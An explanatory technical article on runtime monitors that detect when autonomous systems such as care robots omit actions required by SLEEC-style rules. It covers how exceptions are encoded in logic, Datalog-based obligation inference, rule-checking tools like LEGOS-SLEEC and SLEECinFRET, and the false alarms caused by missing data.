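# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems for omitted obligations

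## What a monitor for omitted actions does

Runtime monitoring means checking a system's behaviour against written requirements while the system is running. A monitor for omitted obligations looks for one kind of fault, in which the system fails to do something the rules require in its situation. The system may be a robot, a vehicle or software that acts on someone's behalf. The monitor runs alongside the system, determines from the rules what the system must do now, and issues a warning when the required action does not occur.

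*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. The robot fetches the ingredients for a pasta dish, gives reminders about the cooking steps, and can detect that its user is lying on the floor. One of its rules requires it to call emergency support within four minutes of a fall, unless the user does not agree to the call. In one candidate design, the engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before it responded to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the errand after three minutes and takes two more to make the call, to which the user agrees. It has broken the rule by calling one minute late, although no rule forbade anything it did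 in those five minutes.

### The terms

An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, with little human oversight. A *rule* is a written requirement on what the system does in a given situation. A *trigger* is the condition that makes a rule apply (here, the fall), and an *obligation* is the action that the rule then requires (the call). An *omission* is an obligation that the system has not carried out by the time it is due, so a call in the fifth minute comes too late to prevent one. A *prohibition* is a requirement not to do something, which the system breaks by acting.

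A prohibition is different from the absence of an obligation, though the two are easy to confuse. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) distinguishes them with the example of a nursing-home robot, which may open a window even if no rule obliges it to, but not if a rule obliges it not to.

The monitor works on a *trace*, the time-ordered record of conditions and actions it receives. For rules of this kind, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) defines a trace as a finite sequence of points. Each point holds the set of events that occurred there, a value for everything the system measures, and the time. In the care robot's case, the fall and the call are events, while the user's agreement is a measured value that the robot looks up when needed.

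For each obligation, the monitor gives a *verdict*: fulfilled, violated or not yet known. It needs the third value because a trace from a running system is always unfinished. Two minutes after the fall, for example, a missing call is not yet a violation. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, write this verdict as a question mark and assign it when some continuations of the trace would satisfy the requirement and others would violate it.

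Most of what follows needs only three logical signs. A ∧ B means "A and B", ¬A means "not A", and A → B means "A implies B". An implication is false only when A is true and B is false. It is true whenever A is false, which fits how people read rules, since nobody can break the rule about falls on a day without a fall.

Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, offer a simple specimen from the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations for blood banks. A blood bank must test every donation for hepatitis B, except donations of source plasma, a blood component. With the names written out, the requirement on any item x is:

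donation(x) ∧ ¬source_plasma(x) → tested(x)

The blood bank breaks it exactly when the left side is true and the right side is false:

donation(x) ∧ ¬source_plasma(x) ∧ ¬tested(x)

Checking for omissions amounts to searching the record for cases of the second formula.

### One turn of the cycle

Mirani (2025), in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, describes a monitor that does this and very little else. Take the rule that the system must call support when the temperature exceeds 30 degrees. The monitor first reads the conditions, which the system supplies, for example from its sensors. Suppose the temperature is 34. The monitor then computes which obligations follow from the rules under those conditions, a step called *obligation inference*, for which Mirani uses the logic programming language Datalog. Here one obligation follows, to call support.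 Next the monitor reads the list of actions observed in reality and compares the two. Each obligation has its own true-or-false output, which becomes true if and only if the monitor has inferred the obligation and the action is missing from the observations:

violation_of_callSupport = callSupport ∧ ¬observed_callSupport

If the output is true, the monitor raises a warning.

On the right of that line, callSupport is the obligation to call support, and observed_callSupport records that the call was made. A program that used one symbol for both could not detect when the obligation had gone unmet. An earlier paper, *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2024), similarly separates conditions from obligations, with no symbols shared between what the robot senses and what it is obliged to do.

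The monitor also infers the robot's obligations independently of the robot's control software. If that software wrongly determines that no call is due, or gives dinner priority over the emergency, the monitor can still identify the right obligation. However, the monitor is not independent of the robot where they share inputs. If both use the same fall detector and it misses a fall, nothing triggers the robot to call or the monitor to issue a warning.

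This monitor also produces only a warning. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "enforcer" for a component that changes what the system does.

### Why a missing action is harder to detect than a wrong one

The comparison step has four possible outcomes for any one action.

| Obligation inferred? | Action observed? | Result |
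|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fulfilled |
| Yes | No | Omission: the monitor warns |
| No | Yes | No omission, though the action may break a prohibition |
| No | No | Nothing to report |

The record of actions is empty in both the second and fourth rows, so only the inferred obligation distinguishes a serious failure from a period in which no action was required.

Dinesh and colleagues work through a small record in which this happens. A blood bank registers a donation of source plasma, then registers another donation that is not source plasma, and then tests the first. The regulations required a test of the second donation, not the first, but the record shows the second only as registered. Someone who read the record without knowing the regulations would have no reason to question the second entry and might think the bank was careful.

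A wrong action, by contrast, leaves an event in the record. Bartocci and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that must never show yellow immediately after red. A monitor needs a rule that forbids this sequence, but it can wait for yellow to follow red and then apply the rule. An omission produces no such event, so the monitor has to start from the rule and keep track of which obligations are outstanding.

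Bartocci and colleagues describe the formal asymmetry behind this in temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually". A single forbidden event violates the requirement that something never happen, but no finite record can violate the requirement that something eventually happen, because the action might still come at the next moment. A monitor could therefore never report a violation of the rule "call for help" if the rule gave no indication of when to call.

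So the rule has to specify when waiting ends. This can be a deadline, like the care robot's four minutes, or an event that closes the opportunity to act. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (Modgil, Oren and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traffic warden who sees a car parked on a yellow line during restricted hours and must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving the scene. The warden violates the rule only if they leave without doing either.

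An action missing from the record may also have taken place without anyone reporting it. Modgil and colleagues discuss a supplier who is waiting for payment. If the monitor relies on the supplier to report that the money has arrived, the supplier can keep quiet and have the customer's finance department punished for a debt it has paid. They would require the parties to agree in advance on a trusted observer for each fact. Framing the department for a wrong action would be harder, because someone would have to invent an event rather than just withhold a report of one.

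### Monitoring, testing and proof

Engineers can also look for omissions before deployment. Calinescu and colleagues found the late emergency call described above by having a verification tool search a formal model of the robot's design for behaviour that breaks the rule. The tool returned the sequence of fall, delay and late call as a counterexample. A proof of this kind covers everything the model can do, including combinations of events that no engineer had thought of. However, it requires a model, and its result applies to the real robot only as far as the model matches it.

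Verifying a system before it runs is often impractical. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) describes two situations in which checking at run time is the workable option. In the first, no formal specification of the system is available, as in open systems where independent parties contribute programs whose internals nobody else can inspect. In the second, a specification exists, but analysing it would take too much computation.

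Testing doesn't require a model of the system's internal workings. The tester puts the system, or a simulation of it, into chosen situations and observes what it does. These situations can be derived from the rules. For example, the tool of Mirani and colleagues generated 13 test cases from a small set of requirements about opening a window. Each test case is a trace that satisfies or violates a requirement. Testing can expose an omission only in the situations tested.

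A runtime monitor examines only the current execution. Bartocci and colleagues describe this as accepting limited coverage in return for precise information about what the system did. The monitor needs observable behaviour and a set of rules, and it can handle a situation that no tester foresaw as long as some rule applies. A proof can remove the late call from the design, but a monitor that checks the four-minute rule reports the omission only after the four minutes are over, with the user still on the floor. The methods therefore work best together, and Calinescu and colleagues use the same rules for verification before deployment and as guardrails in the running robot.

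### Where the idea comes from

This kind of monitoring comes partly from research on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs, called agents, interact. Designers of these systems borrowed the term "norm", meaning an expected behaviour in a social setting, from the social sciences and law. They could prevent agents from breaking norms, or leave them free to do so and watch them. Dastani and colleagues point out that the second approach makes monitoring necessary. Modgil and colleagues applied that approach to electronic contracts, with a trial implementation based on an aerospace contract. Their monitor follows each norm from activation to expiry, including whether it is violated, and can report which observation caused each change in the norm's status.

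Monitoring for omitted actions also grew out of runtime verification of software. Researchers in that field started a workshop under that name in 2001, and it became an annual conference in 2010. The blood-bank study by Dinesh and colleagues appeared at the 2008 workshop and combined the main parts of such a monitor before the work on robots did: obligations drawn from a regulation with exceptions, and a record to check them against.

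Later work added a way to turn human values into rules that a robot can follow. In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for writing SLEEC rules, which state social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements. The people involved identify the relevant principles, relate them to what the robot can do, look for concerns, and settle conflicts between norms. They then label and reassess the resulting rules, repeating the later steps until they find no more exceptions to add. Researchers at the University of York presented a formal language and checking tools in *Specification, Validation and Verification* (2023). Nicolas Troquard and colleagues showed how to translate the rules into classical logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023).

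Mahrokh Mirani, Franco Raimondi and Troquard, at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, then worked on computing the obligations quickly enough for a robot's limited onboard hardware. Their 2024 paper defined obligation inference and tried it on a care-home robot and a charity-donation program, but left its use on running robots for later. Mirani's 2025 paper added the comparison with observed actions by extending FRET, a NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English. FRET already had a connection to robot monitoring through another tool, Ogma, and *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how Ogma uses FRET's output. A 2026 conference paper by the three researchers with Paola Inverardi and Patrizio Pelliccione combined formalisation, inference and monitoring in FRET, but only for rules without time limits. *SLEECinFRET*, presented in May 2026, accepts deadlines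 and other timing constraints but includes neither inference nor monitoring. Neither version can therefore monitor the care robot's four-minute rule.

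## How rules with exceptions determine what is owed

A monitor can report an omission only if the rules determine what the system owes in its current situation. SLEEC rules start as English sentences that lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others have agreed on. Translating these sentences into logic is mostly routine, except for the word "unless", which has two different meanings in published encodings.

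### Writing the rules

In Townsend and colleagues' method, the first version of a rule covers the ordinary case, and later rounds of discussion tend to add exceptions. De Sanctis and colleagues used this method for a humanoid robot that guides diabetes patients through diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. They drafted the rules themselves, then interviewed four experts one at a time, revising the rules as they went. One rule covers the start of a training session, when some patients want the door closed for privacy. Its last exception originally covered physical discomfort. After two experts commented, they changed it to cover a room that is too warm, where the robot must ask permission to keep the door open. One expert also proposed a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness during an exercise. The final set has nine rules. All four experts were academics in computing fields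 who had published on SLEEC rules, so the interviews included no nurse or patient.

Every SLEEC rule has the same general pattern:

if C0 then O0,

unless C1 in which case O1,

unless C2 in which case O2,

and so on for as many exceptions as the rule needs. C0 is the trigger and O0 the default obligation. Each "unless" line is an exception, with its own condition and usually its own obligation.

The York version of this syntax also came out of work with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues report in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025) that these experts strongly preferred it to alternatives such as if-then-else statements, because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. However, an if-then-else statement would have forced the writer to decide which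 exception takes precedence.

### The curtain rule, step by step

The standard example comes from Townsend and colleagues' work on nursing homes. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed, the robot should keep them closed and tell the user why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

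*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* translates this sentence into logic in stages. It first removes the ambiguity of "tells", which refers once to a request that the robot hears and once to something the robot must say. It then gives each piece of information a symbol. The symbols asks, undressed and distressed stand for conditions that the robot senses, while open, not_open and explain stand for obligations. The symbol not_open is separate from ¬open because it stands for a prohibition.

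Then comes "unless". Many people would read "A unless B" as an exclusive "or", meaning that exactly one of the two is true. Troquard and colleagues argue against this with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". On the exclusive reading, Ana attends if she is not in Rome and stays away if she is. But a speaker can add that Ana may still attend remotely from Rome, and nobody would call that a contradiction. The philosopher Paul Grice used this kind of test to separate what a sentence means from what it merely suggests. The sentence about Ana means only that she attends if she is not in Rome, so "A unless B" becomes:

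¬B → A

If "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" also meant that the robot never has to open them for an undressed user, the rule would contradict the exception for distress.

The words "in which case" add an obligation for when the exception does apply. "A unless B in which case C" therefore becomes:

(¬B → A) ∧ (B → C)

The curtain rule uses this construction twice, with the exception for distress sitting inside the exception for undress. The inner part becomes (¬distressed → not_open ∧ explain) ∧ (distressed → open), and it applies only if the user asks and is undressed. Since "if p, then if q then r" is the same as "if p and q, then r", all the conditions can move to the left of the arrow:

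asks ∧ ¬undressed → open

asks ∧ undressed ∧ ¬distressed → not_open ∧ explain

asks ∧ undressed ∧ distressed → open

Whenever the user asks, exactly one of the three left-hand sides is true, so a monitor can always determine what the robot owes. Suppose an undressed but calm user asks, and the robot silently leaves the curtains closed. The robot has met its obligation to keep them closed but has omitted the required explanation.

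### Two readings of a chain of exceptions

That derivation put each exception inside the one before it. On this *nested* reading, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold too. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could also place the brackets from the left, so that each new exception overrides everything before it. On that *last-wins* reading, the last exception that holds determines the obligation, whatever the earlier ones say. Mirani and colleagues adopted it in their 2024 paper on Datalog, where a rule with two exceptions becomes:

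C0 ∧ C2 → O2

C0 ∧ ¬C2 ∧ C1 → O1

C0 ∧ ¬C2 ∧ ¬C1 → O0

With two exceptions, the readings differ in one case out of four.

| Does C1 hold? | Does C2 hold? | Nested | Last-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | O0 | O0 |
| Yes | No | O1 | O1 |
| Yes | Yes | O2 | O2 |
| No | Yes | O0 | O2 |

In the curtains example, the last row describes a user who is dressed and highly distressed. Under the nested reading, the default obligation applies, which is to open the curtains. Under the last-wins reading, the obligation for distress applies, which is also to open them. The field's standard example therefore doesn't show that the two readings disagree.

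The two readings can give different results when the rule gains another exception. Mirani and colleagues added a third, for a user who is in a different room from the window, in which case the robot must refuse and say so. If a dressed, calm user asks from another room, the last-wins reading requires the refusal, as they intended. Under the nested reading, the later exceptions apply only if the user is undressed, so the robot must open the curtains.

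A rule from the rehabilitation centre has more at stake. It applies when a patient is not exercising during a training session, and by default the robot must show the next exercise after a minute's rest. It has three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot must encourage them.
- If the patient has already had encouragement, the robot must ask on its screen how they want to proceed.
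- If the patient has physical problems resulting from the exercises, the robot must tell them that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

Suppose a patient has completed every repetition, has needed no encouragement, and now has physical problems. On the nested reading, the first exception doesn't apply, so the others are ignored and the robot owes this patient the next exercise. On the last-wins reading, the robot must instead suspend the session and alert the nurse. Two monitors that use different readings would therefore give opposite reports from the same rule and sensor data.

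| What the robot does | Nested monitor | Last-wins monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the next exercise | No warning | Reports two omissions: the notice of suspension and the alert to the nurse |
| Suspends the session and alerts the nurse | Reports one omission: the next exercise | No warning |

De Sanctis and colleagues say the last exception takes priority, but their code requires all the earlier ones to hold. They defend the order of the exceptions as proportionate because trying encouragement before checking for physical problems avoids needless interruptions to sessions and lets the robot distinguish a lapse in motivation from a real problem. They add that severe problems belong in the robot's main control software, not in these rules.

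This defence is reasonable for a patient who stops early, but it does not cover one who finishes the set in pain. The robot has no reason to encourage that patient, so it never reaches the exception about the nurse. A monitor that used only these rules would also report nothing if the main software failed to raise the alarm in a severe case. The team's tests of the running system could not have exposed the problem, because the team derived the expected obligations from the same semantics.

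In other rules, the writers clearly meant the last-wins reading. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts, to warn people that it is filming. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead. If the temperature exceeds 35 degrees, it has no obligation, because the heat suggests a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy. Their semantics tests the temperature first, so at 40 degrees with nobody nearby, the drone has no obligation, whereas a nested monitor would report a missing alarm.

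The reading varies by tool, and even within one research group. The York tools and LEGOS-SLEEC, a checking tool from the University of Toronto, use the last-wins reading. SLEECinFRET uses the nested one, although its three authors also wrote the 2024 Datalog paper. A team that checks a rule in LEGOS-SLEEC and then enters the same words into SLEECinFRET could therefore end up with different obligations.

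Rule writers can avoid the problem by repeating the conditions of earlier exceptions in each new one, as in "unless the user is undressed and highly distressed". Both readings then give the nested result. The York language also accepts curly brackets that mark which part of a rule an exception applies to.

### Rules that no behaviour can satisfy

A set of rules can still go wrong when each rule is clear on its own. Mirani and colleagues demonstrate this in SLEECinFRET with a nursing-home robot. A general rule of the home forbids opening the window in freezing weather. A SLEEC rule requires the robot to open the window when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must not. For a dressed user, the two rules come to:

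freezing → ¬open_window

asks ∧ ¬undressed → open_window

Suppose a dressed user asks the robot to open the window on a freezing day. Opening it breaks the prohibition, and leaving it shut is an omission. A monitor that checks both rules will issue a warning either way, so the warning is no evidence of how well the robot behaved.

These rules are logically consistent because there is at least one situation, a mild day, in which a robot can satisfy both. But they are not *realizable*. A set of requirements is realizable if some implementation could satisfy all of them for every input the environment might supply, and the robot controls neither the weather nor the user's requests. SLEECinFRET's realizability check returns the freezing day as a counterexample.

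The paper's repair makes the SLEEC rule apply only when the user asks and the temperature is not below freezing. The new rule set passes the check, but it leaves the robot with no duty to respond when someone asks on a freezing day. The curtain rule at least requires an explanation, and an exception for frost could require one here.

Using separate symbols for "must not open" and "need not open" creates another problem. A logic solver treats open_window and do_not_open_window as unrelated, so it will accept rules that require both at once unless someone states that they exclude each other. De Sanctis and colleagues add such statements to their model, for instance that the robot must never have to open and close the door at the same time.

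Conflicts can also depend on timing. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, call a conflict *situational* if it arises only in particular circumstances. In one of their examples, a robot that has called for support must open the curtains within 40 minutes, but another rule forbids it from opening them for 30 minutes after a dressed user's request. If the request comes ten minutes after the call, the ban lasts until the deadline, and the monitor will eventually report a violation that the robot could no longer avoid.

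A rule is *redundant* if removing it would not permit any new behaviour. Suppose a request obliges the robot to signal at once, and the signal obliges it to open the curtains within 20 minutes. A further rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request is redundant. Redundant rules are mostly a nuisance for a monitor, since one failure can produce two warnings.

*Insufficiency* is more serious. Rules are insufficient if the system can obey all of them and still do something that the people who wrote them wanted to prevent. The monitor then gives no warning, because no rule makes the missing action an obligation. Rules can also be too restrictive and forbid something the system ought to do. For example, a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and must leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, cannot stay for half an hour.

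### What the checking tools cover and what they found

Three sets of tools look for these faults before anyone builds a monitor from the rules.

| | LEGOS-SLEEC | York tools | SLEECinFRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Across the whole rule set | Between pairs of rules | Through realizability |
| Redundancy | Yes | Between pairs of rules | No |
| Insufficiency | Yes | No | No |
| Other functions | Finds overly restrictive rules | Checks a model of the system against the rules | Simulates requirements and generates tests |

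LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into first-order logic and uses a solver to search for traces. A rule is redundant if no trace breaks it while satisfying all the others. The rules are insufficient if the solver finds a trace that satisfies all of them and still contains the unwanted behaviour, and this trace shows the rule writers how their rules allow that behaviour.

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including care robots, a drone that treats tree diseases and an assistant for hospital triage. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, had written 233 rules for these systems. The tool found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 of insufficiency, and took less than a minute per system. The rule writers dismissed another six reports of insufficiency as spurious. Every rule could be followed in at least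 one situation, probably because the writers had already reviewed the rules by hand.

All nine systems had at least one gap, and gaps outnumbered conflicts by almost two to one. Accordingly, 60% of the repairs added a rule. This is a concern for a monitor of omissions because a missing rule produces no warning, whereas a conflict produces a puzzling one that someone may investigate.

The trial had no control group, and the rule writers also co-wrote the paper, though they worked separately from the tool's developers. The tool can also miss conflicts that emerge only through obligations that come into force later, so finding no conflicts does not prove that there are none.

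Rule writers also need to understand what a tool has found. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the tool's reports after users complained about too much irrelevant data. For situational conflicts, the new reports leave out more than 80% of the sensor values in the old ones. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each tried both versions, and all four resolved problems faster with the new one. But part of the gain came from automatic completion in the new editor, and each person used the two versions on different systems, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the clearer reports.

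The York tools are SLEECVAL, which checks rules against one another, and the broader SLEEC-TK, which also checks designs against rules. They translate each rule into a formal process with a clock, then run pairs of rules together in a model checker. Two rules conflict if they can reach a point where no further event is possible, even if time can still pass. Getir Yaman and colleagues show this with two more rules for the firefighting drone. The first says that if the battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees, the drone must fly home within a minute. The second says that once the drone has sounded its alarm, it must not fly home for five minutes. The checker found a case in which the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the first rule requires the drone to fly home while the second still forbids it.

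They applied the tools to this drone and to a robot that helps people dress. They expect real systems to have tens of rules, not hundreds, which keeps the number of pairs manageable. But some conflicts arise only when three rules combine, so checking pairs cannot reveal them. The conflicts that LEGOS-SLEEC found involved two or three rules each.

SLEECVAL reports a conflict as a list of events and clock ticks, which non-technical users find hard to interpret. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, pass that list to a language model, which describes the conflict in plain English and suggests two repairs. They tested this with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to repair each rule set. Each group fixed two of four problems without the language model and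 all four with it, which took one group 12 and a half minutes and the other the full 25. The participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with the syntax of the suggested rules. Two groups are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

SLEECinFRET can check SLEEC rules together with ordinary engineering requirements. In the window example, the ban on opening the window in freezing weather is an ordinary requirement, so checking the SLEEC rules alone would find no conflict. Mirani and colleagues plan to add checks for redundancy and sufficiency, or to connect the tool to others that have them. So far they have demonstrated the tool on the window example and have not reported a trial with users.

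## Computing obligations and comparing them with observed actions

Inferring obligations can be extremely slow for rules in general, but it is fast for rules in the form that robots usually need. Comparing the inferred obligations with the robot's recorded actions takes one line of code per obligation. That line gives false warnings unless engineers adapt it to prohibitions and record the robot's actions in enough detail.

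### When an obligation follows from the rules

Mirani and colleagues define obligation inference as a yes-or-no question. Given a set of SLEEC rules, a set of observations from the robot's sensors and one particular obligation, does that obligation hold? Mirani later restated the question in terms of *entailment*. The rules Γ and the observations A entail an obligation o if o is true in every assignment of "true" and "false" to the symbols that makes all the rules and observations true. In symbols:

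Γ, A ⊨ o

Suppose a calm, undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains. Every assignment that fits these facts and the curtain rule makes not_open and explain true, so both are obligations. In contrast, open is true in only some of these assignments, so it does not follow. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* includes this second check to show that the translation into logic produces no spurious obligations. A monitor needs both results to be right, because it can overlook an omission if it fails to infer an obligation and can raise a false alarm if it infers a spurious one.

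Entailment also depends on complete information. If the sensors report that the user has asked and is undressed, but report nothing about distress, then the user is calm in some assignments and distressed in others. It follows only that the robot must either open the curtains or keep them closed and explain why, so the monitor can't warn that a specific one of these obligations has been omitted.

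### Why the general problem is hard

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is *coNP-complete*. In such problems, a negative answer is easy to confirm, here with one assignment that satisfies all the rules and makes the obligation false. Confirming a positive answer requires showing that no such assignment exists. Thirty symbols allow more than a billion assignments, and no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

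Their proof expresses 3SAT, a notoriously hard puzzle, as a set of SLEEC rules. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of statements of the form "x or y or z", and the task is to find values that make them all true. Each statement becomes a rule of the form "if x is false then z, unless y". In logic, this rule is ¬x ∧ ¬y → z, which is equivalent to x ∨ y ∨ z. A fast method for SLEEC rules would therefore also solve 3SAT. The SLEEC problem is hard even if every condition and obligation is a single symbol or its negation.

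The same paper identifies a restricted form that a computer can handle in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the rules. In this form, every condition is a negated symbol and every obligation is a plain one. Troquard and colleagues describe restrictions of this sort as drastic, but rule writers choose their own symbols, so this one is milder than it looks. With the symbols silent, dressed and calm, the conditions of the curtain rule become ¬silent, ¬dressed and ¬calm. The rule then qualifies once someone puts its two obligations, to keep the curtains closed and to explain, in separate rules. A rule set falls outside the restricted form if one rule has "dressed" as a condition and another has "undressed".

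Computing obligations is even easier for a running robot whose sensors give every condition a value. In the 3SAT construction, the same symbol can be an obligation in one rule and a condition in the next, and its value is not given. Mirani and colleagues rule out this overlap by separating conditions from obligations. A program can therefore use the sensor values to evaluate the left side of each implication and read the obligations off the right, without any search. The translated rules are longer than the originals because the clause for each exception repeats the conditions of others, but their length grows only with the square of the original length.

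This shortcut works only if no obligation contains "or". The traffic warden's obligation to either post a penalty notice or call a tow truck does, and with enough obligations like it the problem becomes hard again. An engineer can avoid this by defining a single obligation to deal with the car and counting either action as fulfilling it.

### Obligations in Datalog

Datalog is a language for drawing conclusions from tables of facts. Its rules have a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, as in this example from the lecture notes *Modern Datalog*:

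```
hasUncle(x, z) :- hasFather(x, y), hasBrother(y, z).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so z is x's uncle if x has a father y and y has a brother z. A Datalog engine in effect applies every rule to the known facts, adds the results to those facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In plain Datalog, the rules can only recombine names already in the data, so the process always ends.

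Mirani and colleagues use an engine called Soufflé, designed for analysing large programs. A simplified version of their curtain program, without the lines that declare its inputs and outputs, has four rules:

```
open(w)     :- asks(u, w), distressed(u).
open(w)     :- asks(u, w), !distressed(u), dressed(u).
not_open(w) :- asks(u, w), !distressed(u), !dressed(u).
explain(u)  :- asks(u, w), !distressed(u), !dressed(u).
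```

Here u is a user, w is a window, and "!" means "not". The double obligation has two rules with the same conditions, so the monitor can report which half the robot omitted.

Suppose the only fact is that a resident called Rosa asks for the west window. The data do not record that Rosa is distressed or that she is dressed, so both negated conditions succeed, and the program derives `not_open` for the west window and `explain` for Rosa. Treating anything the data do not record as false is called the *closed-world assumption*. Datalog always gives a definite answer, even here, where entailment did not settle the matter.

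When a reading is missing, the computed obligation can depend on how the engineer named a condition. The 2024 paper uses the symbol *dressed*, as above, so a missing reading counts as undressed and the curtains stay closed. Mirani's 2025 version of the rule uses *underdressed* instead, so a missing reading counts as dressed and the robot must open the window. The obligations are opposite even though the English rule and the missing data are nearly the same. For a rule that protects privacy, the 2024 choice is safer.

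The 2025 paper also leaves some doubt about which exception takes priority. It states that later exceptions do, but its formula nests them.

A rule such as "p if not p" has no sensible answer, because assuming p is false makes it true. Soufflé therefore requires *stratified* negation, which means that the program can be divided into layers so that each rule negates only facts from lower layers. The engine finishes each layer before any rule depends on a fact being absent from it. A monitor fits this structure naturally, with sensed conditions and observed actions at the bottom, obligations above them and violations at the top.

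*A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes a case in which an interpreter computed a duty that the rules did not impose. eFLINT is a language for writing norms, such as privacy regulations and contracts, in a form that software can check. In the paper's example, anyone who accesses a dataset must notify whoever controls it, and the administrator controls any dataset that has no other controller. The original eFLINT interpreter registered a set of X-rays and put the administrator in control. When a user called Amy took control, the interpreter kept the administrator as a controller too. When another user, Bob, then accessed the X-rays, the interpreter gave him a duty to notify both, although the rules required him to notify only Amy. Renaming the type "user" to "agent" reversed the result for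 the administrator. A monitor built on that interpreter could therefore have wrongly reported an omission by Bob because of how a type was named.

### How fast the inference runs

Mirani and colleagues timed Soufflé on two programs, using a laptop with an eight-core M1 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory. The first program extends the curtain example to a care home with one robot and many users and rooms, and includes the exception for a user in another room. The rules stay the same while the amount of data grows. With a million users and ten million rooms, Soufflé took about 12 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of rooms.

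The second program is for a software agent that gives to charity on someone's behalf. The agent must choose the charity with the fewest donations so far and settle ties by the person's order of preference. The team wrote this as one SLEEC rule with an exception for every charity after the first, so each extra charity adds a Datalog rule. The running time barely changed when the number of previous donors rose from 100 to a million. It grew much more with more charities, though Soufflé still handled up to 1,000 rules in less than 15 minutes without compiling the program in advance.

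The slow part of the charity example is mostly a product of how the team wrote it. The rule for each charity tests every more preferred charity to make sure that none of them has the fewest donations. For 1,000 charities, the program contains about half a million of these tests. Two rules could replace them all:

```
beaten(c) :- fewest(c), fewest(d), prefers(d, c).
donate(c) :- fewest(c), !beaten(c).
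```

A charity is beaten if the person prefers another charity that ties with it, and the agent donates to the tied charity that is not beaten. The charities are now data instead of rules, and the care-home experiment suggests that Soufflé handles large amounts of data well.

Both experiments are far larger than a robot would need. A care home has dozens of residents, and the nine systems that Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on had about 26 rules each. The number of rules or residents alone is therefore unlikely to stop a monitor from running on the robot.

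The timings are less informative about how soon a warning would appear. A monitor has to repeat the inference whenever a condition changes, on a processor that may be much slower than a laptop's and also has to handle navigation and vision. Each run has fixed overhead, such as loading the data, which matters little in a 12-second job but could take up most of the time in a very small one. The experiments also started from ready-made facts. On a real robot, working out from a camera image that someone is undressed could easily take longer than inferring what follows from it. A one-second delay would not matter for a rule about calling for help within four minutes, but it could make a monitor useless for a rule about braking.

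### The comparison

Mirani's extension of FRET turns each written rule into a Datalog program, along with a formula in temporal logic. For the rule about calling support in a hot room, the program contains:

```
callSupport() :- temperature(t), t > 30.
violation_of_callSupport() :- callSupport(), !observed_callSupport().
```

These two lines are simple enough to run by hand. In each of these situations the temperature is 34 degrees.

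| What happens | Facts the monitor receives | What it derives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot calls, and the log records it | temperature(34), observed_callSupport | callSupport | No warning, correctly |
| The robot does not call | temperature(34) | callSupport, violation_of_callSupport | Correct warning |
| The robot calls, but the log loses the record | temperature(34) | callSupport, violation_of_callSupport | False alarm |

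The monitor receives exactly the same facts in the last two rows, so no cleverer rule could tell them apart. Only better recording could.

The closed-world assumption causes the false alarm, but the correct warning in the second row also depends on it. Under entailment alone, an empty log would not prove that the robot had made no call, because it might have made one without recording it. The monitor could therefore never report an omission. Engineers who use the closed-world assumption are treating the log as complete for every action it covers. This is reasonable for phone calls if the robot's phone software logs each one, but much less so if the monitor has to recognise the action on camera.

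Missing data about conditions can prevent a warning or cause a false one. If a temperature reading is missing, the monitor issues no warning, just as when a fall goes undetected. If the missing fact belongs to an exception, the monitor applies the default obligation and may warn that the robot omitted an action it was right not to take.

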